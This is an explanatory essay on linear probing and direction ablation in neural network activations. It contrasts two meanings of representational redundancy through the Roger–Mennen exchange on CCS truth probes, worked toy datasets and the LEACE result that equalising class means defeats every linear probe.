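# Two meanings of redundancy in neural representations: many predictive directions versus information that survives removal

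## What do probing and ablation measure?

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers can often use them to predict a concept, such as the gender of the person a text describes or whether a statement is true. Loosely speaking, a network represents a concept redundantly when it holds the same information more than once. A 2023 result shows why this idea is hard to make exact. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger found that twenty linear probes with mutually orthogonal directions could each classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations with similar accuracy. But after he removed a single other direction from the activations, newly trained probes did no better than guessing.

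Work on gender shows the same tension. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the gender information in word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words in a language model). But in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), removing one dimension was enough to mitigate the gender information that linear methods could find. Some basic geometry and statistics explain how both findings can be right.

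### Directions and probes

A network computes its output in layers. The numbers it computes at one layer for one input form an *activation vector*, which we can treat as a point in d-dimensional space. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides the network into two parts, one that turns the input into this vector and one that turns the vector into an output. In Roger's two models, d was 1,024 and 4,096. The examples below use d = 2 to keep the arithmetic simple.

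A *direction* is a vector of length one in this space. The value of an activation along a direction is their dot product, which is found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The activation (9, 2) has the value 9 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 7 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Two directions are orthogonal (at right angles) when their dot product is zero, as with (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Each neuron is also a direction, with 1 in its own coordinate and 0 in the others. Early work looked for concepts in individual neurons, but Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that a concept may lie along any direction, that is, any weighted mix of neurons.

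A *linear probe* is a simple classifier or regressor trained to predict a label from activation vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form, which multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, adds a bias, and passes the result through an output function. For a label with two values, the probe needs only one weight vector w and one number b. It computes the score w·x + b for an activation x and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative.

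The points with a score of exactly zero form the *decision boundary*. It is a line in two dimensions and a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions in d dimensions, and it is perpendicular to w. Changing b slides the boundary along w without turning it. Multiplying w and b by the same positive factor leaves the boundary in place and changes only how confident the probe's predictions are. For most purposes, then, only the direction of w matters, and the *probe direction* is w scaled to length one. The prediction depends only on the activation's value along that direction.

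### What a probe has to beat

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a probe accuracy of 87.8% is high or low. If 88% of the examples have the same label, the probe does slightly worse than always guessing that label without using the activations. *Chance level* is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, which equals the share of examples in the majority class, or 50% when there are two equally large classes.

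A probe can also score well by fitting chance patterns in its training examples. In 4,096 dimensions, some linear probe will almost always fit any labels on a few hundred examples, even random ones, so researchers measure accuracy on inputs held out of training. Hewitt and Liang proposed a further check in 2019, called the control task, in which researchers randomise the labels, train the same kind of probe, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. Belinkov reports that linear probes tend to do well in this comparison and nonlinear ones badly, which is one reason to start with linear probes.

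Even an untrained direction can beat a constant guess. Roger found that random linear probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Part of this comes from his scoring rule, which swaps all the predictions whenever accuracy falls below half, because the method he was testing uses no labels and so cannot tell "true" from "false". Still, 75% accuracy from a trained probe would have meant little on those datasets.

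Accuracy can also miss information that a probe detects. Suppose that 90% of the statements in a dataset are true, and that a probe can distinguish two halves of the data, one in which every statement is true and one in which 80% are. The best guess is "true" in both halves, so the probe's accuracy is 90%, the same as always guessing "true". But if it assigns "true" a probability near 1 in the first half and 0.8 in the second, its average cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label) is about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for assigning 0.9 everywhere. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, therefore defines the baseline as the lowest expected loss that any constant prediction can reach. *Linearly available information* is whatever a linear probe can use to get below that baseline.

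### Covariance, correlation and R²

The next table lists four two-dimensional activations, each with a label y of +1 or −1. They are the entire dataset, so there are no held-out examples. Every column has mean zero, which simplifies the arithmetic.

| | Label y | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | +1 | 9 | 2 |
| Input B | +1 | −3 | 6 |
| Input C | −1 | 3 | −6 |
| Input D | −1 | −9 | −2 |
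| Variance | 1 | 45 | 20 |
| Covariance with y | | 3 | 4 |
| Correlation with y | | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| R² for y | | 0.2 | 0.8 |

*Variance* is the average squared difference from the mean. For coordinate 1 it is (81 + 9 + 9 + 81)/4 = 45. *Covariance* measures whether two columns move together. It is the average, across rows, of the product of the two columns' differences from their means. For coordinate 1 and the label it is (9 − 3 − 3 + 9)/4 = 3.

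Covariance depends on units. Doubling every entry of coordinate 1 doubles its covariance with the label, though the coordinate predicts the label no better than before. *Correlation* corrects for this by dividing the covariance by the square roots of both variances, so it always lies between −1 and 1.

*R²* is the share of the label's variance that the best linear prediction explains. The best prediction from coordinate 2 alone is 0.2 times its value, which gives 0.4, 1.2, −1.2 and −0.4 for the four inputs. The average squared error is 0.2 and the label's variance is 1, so the prediction explains 0.8 of the variance. With a single predictor, *R²* is the squared correlation between the predictor and the label.

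With both coordinates, the formula x₁/15 + x₂/5 gives every label exactly, so R² is 1. The shares 0.2 and 0.8 add up to 1 because the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The R² values of uncorrelated predictors can't sum to more than 1, so two coordinates that each had an R² of 0.9 would have to be correlated.

Values along two orthogonal directions can be correlated, because correlation also depends on the data. Along (0.6, 0.8), the four inputs have the values 7, 3, −3 and −7. Along the orthogonal direction (0.8, −0.6), they have the values 6, −6, 6 and −6. The correlation between these two lists is 0.37. Orthogonality alone therefore does not justify Roger's description of his orthogonal probes as "using completely different information".

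### Class means

The *class mean* is the average activation of all inputs with the same label. Here it is (3, 4) for the inputs labelled +1 and (−3, −4) for those labelled −1. Subtracting the second mean from the first gives (6, 8), and dividing by its length, 10, gives the *mean-difference direction*, the unit vector (0.6, 0.8).

The entries 6 and 8 are twice the covariances 3 and 4 in the table because, with two equally large classes labelled +1 and −1, a coordinate's covariance with the label is half the gap between its class means. The mean-difference direction is therefore proportional to the vector of these covariances, and does not depend on how widely each coordinate varies for other reasons.

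A trained probe does account for the scatter. The regression weights 1/15 and 1/5 are in the ratio 1 to 3, so the probe direction is roughly (0.32, 0.95), well away from (0.6, 0.8). Coordinate 1 has a sizeable gap between the classes, but it varies so much within each class that the best predictor gives it a small weight. Marks and Tegmark describe the same effect for logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier. If the activations vary along another feature whose direction is not orthogonal to the truth direction, the direction found by logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction, which cancels the interference.

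Their own simplest probe uses the difference between the class means. When the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, they correct this difference with the inverse of the *covariance matrix*, the square array of all variances and covariances among the coordinates, computed from the scatter within each class. One label can therefore have two natural directions, one along which the class averages differ and one that predicts best.

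### Ablating a direction

To ablate a direction w of length one, subtract from each activation its component along w:

x − (x·w)w

Input A is (9, 2), and its value along (0.6, 0.8) is 7. Ablation gives (9, 2) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, −3.6). The new point's value along (0.6, 0.8) is 2.88 − 2.88 = 0, and its value along (0.8, −0.6) is still 6. If the ablated direction w does not have length one, the subtracted term must be divided by the squared length of w.

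This is an *orthogonal projection*. It leaves values unchanged along all directions orthogonal to w, and as Ravfogel and colleagues note, it moves each activation to the nearest point with no component along w. Applied to a whole dataset, it removes one dimension of variation from the activations. Here, "ablation" means this operation on activations, though elsewhere in interpretability research it often means switching off a neuron or another part of a network.

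Testing the original probe after ablating the direction it uses does not show what information remains in the activations. For example, a probe that uses only the sign of coordinate 2 classifies all four inputs in the table correctly. Ablating the direction (0, 1) sets coordinate 2 to zero for every input, so the probe gives them all the same score and its accuracy falls to chance. The scores would be identical for any data, because the ablation removes the only coordinate the probe uses.

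The usual test for surviving information is to train a new probe on the ablated activations. In the example, only coordinate 1 remains. A threshold at 6 separates input A from the others and gets three of the four labels right. That 75% accuracy is above the 50% chance level, so some linearly available information has survived.

Ravfogel and colleagues train a classifier, project its direction out of the representations, train another on what remains, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing the majority class. They had reason to train a new classifier each time. Elazar and Goldberg had shown in 2018, for a different removal technique, that an attribute can seem protected from the classifier used during training while another classifier of the same architecture still extracts it.

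### Predictable, sufficient, needed

Probing and ablation between them answer three questions, and a good deal of confusion about redundancy comes from running them together.

Training a probe on all d coordinates and comparing its performance with chance shows whether it can predict the label from the activations at all. A successful probe is also Harding's test for whether activations bear information about a property. A failed probe is less conclusive, since a linear probe may miss information that a more flexible one would find.

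To test whether a given direction suffices, we keep only each activation's value along that direction and measure how well a threshold or a regression performs on this single number. Coordinate 2 in the table suffices for perfect classification and for an R² of 0.8.

To test whether a direction is needed, we can ablate it, keep everything else, and train a fresh probe. Ablating coordinate 2 lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, so the direction is needed for a perfect score but not for a better-than-chance one. Anyone who claims that a direction is "needed" should specify which of these they mean.

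Barez and colleagues make the same distinction for parts of a network and its behaviour: a part is necessary if the behaviour disappears when the part is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that part active. With directions and probes, though, the "behaviour" is the success of a classifier trained separately from the network, which doesn't show that the network itself relies on the direction. Belinkov cites an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy, in which they trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property. The property was no help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the activations. Harding therefore asks for a separate test of use, in which an intervention that reduces the information in an activation must make the network's output worse.

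These definitions allow Roger's result, which makes it less paradoxical than it looks. Each of the twenty probe directions was nearly sufficient and none was necessary, but the direction he removed, the mean-difference direction, was necessary for any linear prediction better than chance. Roger and a commenter, Alex Mennen, then disagreed about whether this result makes truth a redundant representation.

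## What are the two meanings of redundancy, and how do they come apart?

Roger concluded that his twenty probes did not show redundancy in the data. He was testing Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed for finding a probe for truth from pairs of contradictory statements, without labels. He got the probes by running CCS repeatedly and forcing each new direction to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, he wrote that the later runs' success was "not due to some 'intrinsic redundancy' of the data", because a single direction contained all the linearly available information. He attributed their success to CCS failing to find that direction.

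Mennen replied in the comments that this description of the result was unfair. Suppose that every coordinate of an activation vector is the same quantity X plus a little independent noise. The average of the coordinates contains all the information about X, and subtracting that average from every coordinate removes all of it. Mennen still called such data "plenty redundant", because each coordinate alone gives almost all the information about X. Mennen added that anyone who finds several orthogonal probes that all perform well must be looking at something of this kind.

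Roger conceded that redundancy depends on the definition and that his had not been generous. Mennen had described what Roger called *high-correlation redundancy*, and Roger agreed that both their toy examples and real datasets have it. Roger had meant to reject the idea that redundancy makes it hopeless to look for one direction that encodes everything. That idea would require high levels of what he called *ablation redundancy*, which he saw in neither the toy examples nor the real data.

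Mennen and Roger did not reach agreement. Mennen objected that ablation redundancy measures how nonlinear a feature is and is not a form of redundancy. Roger cited a dictionary definition of "redundant", "able to be omitted without loss of meaning or function", and argued that this makes ablation redundancy the normal kind. Neither questioned the experiment itself.

### The two definitions

Both definitions concern the performance of linear probes, which we can measure by accuracy or by R².

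- A representation has **high-correlation redundancy** if *there exist* several mutually orthogonal directions such that the value along any one of them predicts the label almost as well as the best probe on the full activation.
- A representation has **ablation redundancy** if, *for every* direction w, some newly trained linear probe still beats chance after we ablate w.

Both kinds of redundancy come in degrees. For high-correlation redundancy, we have to specify how many directions we require and how close each must come to the best probe's performance. For ablation redundancy, we can find the smallest number of directions whose joint ablation reduces every linear probe to chance. If that number is one, there is no ablation redundancy. Roger set no threshold for "high" in either case.

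Finding twenty good orthogonal probes is enough to establish high-correlation redundancy, because the definition only requires that some such set exists. Ablation redundancy must hold for every direction, so it fails if there is even one whose removal destroys the information.

High-correlation redundancy has a limited consequence for ablation. Suppose u and v are orthogonal and each is nearly sufficient. After we ablate either one, a new probe can still read the other and do nearly as well as before. With twenty such directions, we can ablate any nineteen and still read the label from the twentieth. But we can't infer what happens when we ablate a direction outside the set, such as an equal mixture of all twenty.

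We also can't infer from a harmless ablation that the ablated direction has a duplicate. The ablation may be harmless because the label can also be read elsewhere, or because the direction was unrelated to the label.

### Dataset 1: identical copies

In Roger's toy example, every input labelled +1 is at the n-dimensional point (1, …, 1), and every input labelled −1 is at (−1, …, −1). We can assume the two classes are equally large.

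Each coordinate equals the label, so each classifies perfectly by itself. Ablating coordinate 1 moves the two classes to (0, 1, …, 1) and (0, −1, …, −1), but every remaining coordinate still gives the label. We can keep ablating coordinates without causing any errors, as long as any one coordinate remains.

Suppose we now ablate the mean-difference direction, w = (1, …, 1)/√n. The point (1, …, 1) has the value √n along w, and √n times w is (1, …, 1), so the ablation subtracts the whole point and leaves zero. Activations in the other class also become zero. Every input now has the same activation, so no probe can do better than guessing.

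The n coordinates all measure the same quantity, so we can remove n − 1 of them without losing information. Ablating the single direction w subtracts that quantity from every coordinate at once, so none of the information survives.

An ablation sends a point to zero only if the point lies exactly along the ablated direction. If we ablate a direction even one degree away from w, the two classes end up closer together but at different points, so they are still perfectly separable. Every direction in this dataset except w can therefore be removed without loss.

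In reply to Roger's post, a CCS co-author's best guess was that there were twenty probes because many flat boundaries can separate two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space. The co-author regarded probes that sort statements into roughly the same two groups as equivalent for practical purposes, and took the mean-difference result as a sign that there was "functionally one" truth-like feature, whereas Roger's post had counted many. In dataset 1, any direction whose entries do not sum to zero separates the classes perfectly. These directions differ as vectors, but they make the same predictions for every input once we undo any swap of the two labels. A large number of predictive directions therefore doesn't imply a large number of features.

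### Omitting a part, and omitting any part you like

The dictionary phrase "able to be omitted without loss" describes a part of something. In dataset 1, it fits coordinate 3 but not the direction (1, …, 1)/√n. Roger's conclusion, however, was about the whole representation, so we need a rule for getting from the parts to the whole. There are two obvious candidates. We could call a representation redundant if it contains *some* part that we can omit because the rest repeats it, or only if we can omit *any* part without loss. Dataset 1 is redundant by the "some" rule but not by the "any" rule.

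The claim that we can remove any single direction without loss describes the whole code, and it is much stronger than the claim that we can remove one particular direction without loss. It is also slightly stronger than ablation redundancy as defined above, which only requires that some information survives each ablation. The weaker claim is easy to mistake for the stronger one because everyday usage applies "redundant" to both parts and wholes. Merriam-Webster's *Simple Definition of redundant* applies it to parts, such as the redundant statements an editor removes from a paper. Dictionary.com's entry for *redundant* applies it both to paragraphs we can omit from an article and to the genetic code as a whole, in which more than one codon (a group of three bases) can map to the same amino acid.

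Dictionary.com defines a redundant whole as "having one or more extra or duplicate parts or features". That is the "some" rule, which favours Mennen. Nobody who calls the genetic code redundant means that we could remove any feature of it and still make the same proteins. Another example in the entry is a business with two stores on the same street, one of which is redundant. The business could close either store, but closing both would leave the street without one, so being able to omit each part does not mean being able to omit them all.

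Roger's "any" rule has a basis in engineering usage. Merriam-Webster's technical sense of "redundant" describes a part that has the same function as another, so that the whole machine keeps working if the main part fails. To have no single point of failure, a machine needs such a backup for every component. But dataset 1 also meets that standard if its components are its n coordinates, since we can remove any one of them and still classify every input. It fails only if we count every direction in the space as a component, including mixtures of all the coordinates. Two latches on a car's hood don't create a third component made of what they have in common, but in activation space that shared component is a direction like any other, and one projection removes it.

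The disagreement was therefore partly about "some" versus "any" and partly about what counts as a part. Roger's sense is useful for erasing a concept from the activations, because it addresses whether there is a direction whose removal destroys the information. Mennen's helps when the question is whether a search has found the only direction for a concept or one of many.

Mennen seems to me to have the stronger argument about the sentence that started the exchange, though. Roger was explaining why CCS kept finding good probes, and he ruled out redundancy because one ablation destroyed them all. In dataset 1, a repeated search can find n perfect orthogonal probes because the label is copied n times, and one ablation also destroys them all. The ablation's success therefore can't rule out copying as the explanation.

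### Dataset 2: noisy copies

Exact copies are unrealistic, so Mennen's version adds noise. Let coordinate i equal X + εᵢ, where X has variance 1 and the noise terms εᵢ each have variance σ² and are independent of X and of one another. We use ten coordinates and ask how well a linear probe can predict X.

A single coordinate has variance 1 + σ² and covariance 1 with X, so its R² is 1/(1 + σ²). Averaging m coordinates leaves X intact and divides the noise variance by m, which gives an R² of 1/(1 + σ²/m). Since all the coordinates are equally noisy, no linear probe has a higher R² than the average of all ten. If we drop one coordinate, the best probe averages the other nine.

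Ablating the direction (1, …, 1)/√10 subtracts the average from every coordinate. For example, with three coordinates instead of ten and noise terms of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.3, X = 1 gives the activation (1.1, 0.9, 1.3). Its average is 1.1, so the ablation leaves (0, −0.2, 0.2). With the same noise, X = −1 gives (−0.9, −1.1, −0.7), whose average is −0.9, so the ablation leaves the same vector. Only differences between noise terms remain, and those are independent of X, so even a nonlinear probe could not recover any information about X.

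The table gives R² for three noise levels. If there is no noise and X is a label of +1 or −1, dataset 2 becomes dataset 1.

| R² for X, ten coordinates | No noise (dataset 1) | Noise variance 0.01 | Noise variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate alone | 1 | 0.990 | 0.50 |
| Average of all ten | 1 | 0.999 | 0.909 |
| After dropping one coordinate | 1 | 0.9989 | 0.90 |
| After dropping nine coordinates | 1 | 0.990 | 0.50 |
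| After ablating the average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a noise variance of 0.01, the data behave much like dataset 1. Ten orthogonal directions each come within 0.01 of the best probe, which is high-correlation redundancy by any reasonable threshold, but one ablation removes all the predictive information.

With a noise variance of 1, a single coordinate explains only half of the variance of X, while all ten together explain a fraction of 0.909. The individual coordinates are therefore no longer nearly sufficient on their own. Yet removing any one of them reduces the explained fraction by less than 0.01, because the other nine together compensate for the loss. A researcher who only deleted coordinates one at a time would see small losses at both noise levels and could easily miss the difference between them.

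If we use fewer directions, each one can predict better. Averaging the first five coordinates and, separately, the last five gives two orthogonal directions with an R² of 1/(1 + 1/5) = 0.83 each. Averaging the coordinates in pairs gives five directions with an R² of 0.67 each, and the ten single coordinates have an R² of 0.50 each. How much high-correlation redundancy these data have therefore depends on how many directions we choose.

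Noise also makes the remaining R² fall more gradually than in dataset 1 as the ablated direction approaches the average. If we ablate a direction at an angle θ to the average, the remaining R² is 10 sin²θ/(10 sin²θ + σ²). At a noise variance of 0.01, an angle of 10 degrees leaves an R² of 0.97, and an angle of one degree leaves 0.23.

### Copies and contributions

We can't tell from an R² of 0.5 whether a coordinate repeats information that another one provides. If the label is the sum of two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variances, each explains half of the label's variance and together they explain all of it, so neither repeats the other. Two coordinates from dataset 2 with a noise variance of 1 also have an R² of 0.5 each, but together they reach only 0.67 because part of what the second one provides is already in the first.

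When the values along two directions each have an R² above 0.5 with the label, they must overlap to some extent. If each R² is r, and we choose the signs so that both correlate positively with the label, the correlation between the two is at least 2r − 1. This follows because correlations behave like cosines of angles. If each list of values lies at an angle θ from the label, where cos²θ = r, the two lists are at most 2θ apart, and cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. At an R² of 0.9, the correlation is at least 0.8. At 0.5 it can be zero, as in the example of the sum. Similarly, two classifier probes that are each right on 90% of the inputs must both be right on at least 80%. This makes Mennen's remark precise, since several directions that all predict a label very well must share most of their information about it.

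Researchers who select variables for classifiers have used "redundant" in a stricter way. In *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) drew 100 examples for each of two classes centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in both variables. Using both variables separates the classes better than using one, even though the variables look interchangeable, because averaging them keeps the class centres the same distance apart while shrinking the scatter within each class by a factor of √2. Guyon and Elisseeff concluded that only perfectly correlated variables are truly redundant, because the second adds nothing. By this standard, only the noiseless column of the table shows true redundancy.

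The gain from averaging depends on the noise being independent, because averaging cannot cancel an error that all the coordinates share. Suppose we add a shared noise term with variance 0.25 to every coordinate of dataset 2 and keep the independent noise variance at 0.01. One coordinate then has an R² of 1/1.26 = 0.794, and the average of all ten has 1/1.251 = 0.799. These data have high-correlation redundancy even though no probe predicts X especially well, because the definition compares each direction only with the best available probe.

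A reader of Roger's post asked whether an ensemble of the twenty probes would do substantially better than the best one. The reader expected so, reasoning that orthogonal probes use roughly uncorrelated information. Roger expected little improvement, because a linear combination of linear probes is itself a linear probe, and supervised training should already have found that probe if it were better. Another commenter thought that averaging would often help on held-out data by cancelling uncorrelated errors. In the two toy cases, combining ten orthogonal directions raises R² from 0.50 to 0.909 when the noise is independent with variance 1, but only from 0.794 to 0.799 when most of the noise is shared.

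### How twenty orthogonal directions can all predict well

Geometry puts a limit on how closely many orthogonal directions can align with the mean-difference direction. Call that direction m, and let u₁, …, uₖ be orthogonal directions. We can split m into its components along these directions plus a remainder r that is orthogonal to all of them:

m = (m·u₁)u₁ + … + (m·uₖ)uₖ + r

Since m has length one, Pythagoras' theorem gives

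1 = (m·u₁)² + … + (m·uₖ)² + |r|²

Each dot product is the cosine of the angle between m and one of the directions, so the squared cosines sum to at most 1. If twenty directions are equally aligned with m, each can therefore have a cosine of at most √(1/20), or about 0.22, which corresponds to an angle of 77 degrees. If one of the twenty has a cosine of 0.9, its square is 0.81, so the squared cosines of the other nineteen can average at most 0.01, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.1. In general, at most 1/c² orthogonal directions can have a cosine of c or higher with m, so at most four can reach 0.5 and at most eleven can reach 0.3.

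The distance between the class means along a direction is the full distance between them multiplied by this cosine, so along each of the twenty directions the means are only about 22% of the full distance apart. Whether that is enough to separate the classes depends on how widely the activations within each class scatter along the direction.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, divide the gap by the within-class standard deviation and call the result the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). For two classes of equal size with Gaussian scatter, they give AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. AUROC is the probability that a random member of the positive class scores higher than a random member of the negative class. If both classes have the same scatter, a threshold halfway between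 the means has an accuracy of Φ(SNR/2).

In the next table, we apply this to twenty equally aligned directions. We assume the scatter is the same in every direction and express it as a share of the full distance between the class means.

| Within-class standard deviation | Accuracy along m | Accuracy along each of the twenty directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the distance | over 99.9% | 98.7% |
| 9% of the distance | over 99.9% | 89% |
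| 20% of the distance | 99.4% | 71% |

Twenty orthogonal directions can all predict well only if the noise along them is small compared with the distance between the classes. With a scatter of 20%, the mean-difference direction gives an excellent probe but the twenty orthogonal directions give mediocre ones, whereas all of them give excellent probes when the scatter is 5%.

The small cosines also show how little an angle reveals about what a probe predicts. Ying and colleagues point out that ordinary cosine similarity treats all dimensions equally, although only dimensions in which the data vary affect a probe's performance. Their alternative, the Mahalanobis cosine, weights the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the data. For directions u and v it is

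uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv))

which is simply the correlation between the activations' values along u and along v. Two coordinates of dataset 2 with a noise variance of 0.01 have an ordinary cosine of 0 and a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.99.

To test the measure on language models, Ying and colleagues trained probes on 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. They compared each probe with a second probe trained on a different dataset, and checked whether the similarity predicted the first probe's AUROC on that dataset. A straight line fitted to the Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 93% of the variance in AUROC in every condition, while one fitted to the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. When they replaced the second probe with a mean-difference direction, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 79% of the variance on the main data instead of 98%.

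## Why can removing one direction defeat every linear probe?

The numerator of the Mahalanobis cosine, uᵀΣv, is the covariance between the activations' values along u and v. It also identifies the direction to ablate. In a comment on *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Mennen used it to prove that ablating one direction defeats every linear probe whenever a linear function of the activations gives the feature exactly. A theorem in *LEACE* covers labelled classes without that assumption, and with two classes both arguments give the same direction.

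### Mennen's argument

Suppose f(x) = v·x + c for every activation x in the data, where v is a vector of weights and c is a constant. Mennen claims that ablating the direction of Σv leaves a linear probe with no information about f.

If we ablate a unit vector u and train a new probe with weights a on the result, its score (ignoring the bias) is a·x − (x·u)(a·u). This equals w·x, where w = a − (a·u)u is orthogonal to u. So any probe on the ablated activations does the same as some probe on the original activations whose weights are orthogonal to u. If u points along Σv, then wᵀΣv = 0, and

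Cov(w·x, f(x)) = Cov(w·x, v·x) = wᵀΣv = 0

The constant c drops out because adding a constant doesn't change a covariance. Every score a linear probe can still compute is uncorrelated with f, so the best least-squares prediction of f is its mean, and R² is zero.

The dataset of four inputs with class means (3, 4) and (−3, −4) meets Mennen's condition, because x₁/15 + x₂/5 equals the label for every input. Its two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances 45 and 20, so Σv = (45/15, 20/5) = (3, 4), which points along (0.6, 0.8). After we ablate that direction, only the values along (0.8, −0.6) remain, and these are 6 and −6 both for the inputs labelled +1 and for those labelled −1.

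The argument does not work if we ablate v itself. That leaves the directions w with w·v = 0, which are generally not the directions with wᵀΣv = 0. The two conditions agree only if Σv is a multiple of v.

This also holds when f is not exactly linear in x. Let v be the weights of the best least-squares probe for f. Its errors are uncorrelated with every coordinate, since otherwise changing the weights would reduce them. The covariance between w·x and f is therefore still wᵀΣv, and ablating Σv still brings R² to zero. *LEACE* includes a similar extension to labels with arbitrary numerical values, if the loss is squared error.

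Uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. If t is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, then t² is uncorrelated with t even though t determines it. But Mennen pointed out that for Gaussian data, uncorrelated linear features are independent. The ablated activations then contain no information about v·x or anything that depends on v·x alone, such as a class defined by a threshold on v·x, so even a nonlinear probe fails.

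A similar result holds for two well-separated classes, whose activations do not form a single Gaussian cloud, if each class is Gaussian and both have the same covariance matrix. An ablation that makes their means equal then makes their distributions identical. When neither condition holds, a nonlinear probe may still recover the label.

### Equal means leave nothing for a linear probe

A set of activations has *linear guardedness* if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, under any convex loss. *LEACE* proves that this holds if and only if every class has the same mean activation. A loss is *convex* if the loss on the average of two predictions is never higher than the average of their two losses. Squared error, cross-entropy and the hinge loss used in support vector machines are all convex.

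The proof that equal means are sufficient uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, such as squared error, the inequality implies that replacing any number of predictions for the same target with their average never increases the average loss. For example, suppose the target is 1 and a probe outputs 1 for one input and 5 for another. The squared errors are 0 and 16, which average 8. If the probe had output the average, 3, both times, the squared error would have been 4 each time.

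Let a probe compute the score w·x + b, let L be a convex loss, and let μ_y be the mean activation of class y.

1. By Jensen's inequality, the probe's average loss on class y is at least the loss it would have if every member of the class received the class's average score.
2. Because the score is linear in x, that average score is w·μ_y + b.
3. If all classes have the same mean μ, the average score is w·μ + b for every class.
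4. A predictor that ignores its input and always outputs w·μ + b has exactly this loss, so the probe can't beat the best constant prediction.

In symbols:

E[L(w·x + b, y)] ≥ E[L(w·μ_y + b, y)] = E[L(w·μ + b, y)]

The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the classes, their relative sizes or the number of dimensions.

The converse is that if the means differ, some linear probe does beat the best constant prediction. *LEACE* proves this with cross-entropy loss, and the two-class case is short. Let the label y be 0 or 1, let p be the share of inputs labelled 1, and start from the best constant prediction, which assigns label 1 a probability of p for every input. As we move the weights away from zero, the gradient of the expected loss is

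E[(p − y)x] = −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

If the two means differ, the gradient is not zero, so a small step in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss below that of any constant prediction.

Guardedness has a third equivalent form, in terms of covariance. For a 0/1 label,

Cov(x, y) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

so the means are equal exactly when every coordinate has zero covariance with the label. The same equivalence holds with more classes if we give each class its own 0/1 indicator.

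With two classes, ablating the mean-difference direction is therefore always enough. The difference μ₁ − μ₀ lies entirely along that direction, so the ablation makes the class means equal. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed this operation, calling it Mean Projection, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, and *LEACE* later proved that it guarantees linear guardedness.

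We can now connect this to Mennen's argument. The least-squares weights v for a 0/1 label satisfy Σv = Cov(x, y), and therefore

Σv = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Mennen's direction is the mean-difference direction. Multiplying by the covariance matrix turns the direction that predicts best into the direction we have to remove.

The same relation holds for some other common probes. Multiplying the weights of Marks and Tegmark's corrected probe by the within-class covariance matrix gives the mean difference. They also prove that logistic regression finds the same direction as their corrected probe if the two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix.

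### Only one direction works

Many directions can predict a two-valued label, but Marks and Tegmark note that a projection that removes a single dimension can eliminate the linearly recoverable information only if it removes the mean-difference direction. They derive this from the theorem that equal class means are sufficient to defeat every linear probe, but ruling out the other directions requires the converse, that equal means are necessary. If we ablate a direction at an angle θ to the mean difference, the distance between the class means is sin θ times what it was. Unless θ is 0 or 180 degrees, this leaves a gap that some linear probe can use. The result also holds for non-orthogonal projections, including the one that gives *LEACE* its name.

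Removing a single direction defeats every linear probe only if that direction contains the entire gap between the class means. In the dataset of identical copies, increasing the number of copies from 2 to 2,000 adds 1,998 perfect orthogonal predictors, but we still have to ablate only one direction. So for a two-valued label, the number of directions we have to ablate can't measure how many times the data repeat the label.

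With k classes, we have to make k means equal. This requires removing the k − 1 differences between one class's mean and the others, which takes up to k − 1 directions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues give this number for their own methods, and in *LEACE*, erasing 18 part-of-speech tags from the language model BERT removed 17 dimensions. Fewer directions are enough if the means line up. For example, three classes called small, medium and large might have their means on one line, and a single ablation would then make all three equal.

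The k − 1 rule reflects the number of labels, not redundancy. Suppose three classes are at the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ablating either coordinate makes two classes indistinguishable, so neither coordinate duplicates the other. Yet no single ablation defeats every linear probe, so these data have ablation redundancy as defined. To avoid counting this as redundancy, we should compare the number of directions we must ablate with k − 1 rather than 1.

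### Accuracy is not a convex loss

The theorem doesn't cover accuracy, which counts every error equally, no matter how large the miss. Suppose class A has ten one-dimensional activations, nine at +1 and one at −9, and class B is the mirror image, with nine at −1 and one at +9. Both class means are zero, but a threshold at 0 still classifies 18 of the 20 inputs correctly (90%).

A probe trained with a convex loss would ignore this coordinate. If it gave the coordinate a weight of 0.1, its average cross-entropy would be 0.704, compared with 0.693 for assigning each class a probability of one half, because the loss falls slightly on eighteen inputs but rises much more on each of the other two. If class A had 99 activations at +1 and one at −99, and class B were the mirror image, the threshold would be right 99% of the time. A linear classifier can't be perfect when the class means are equal,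 but its accuracy can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

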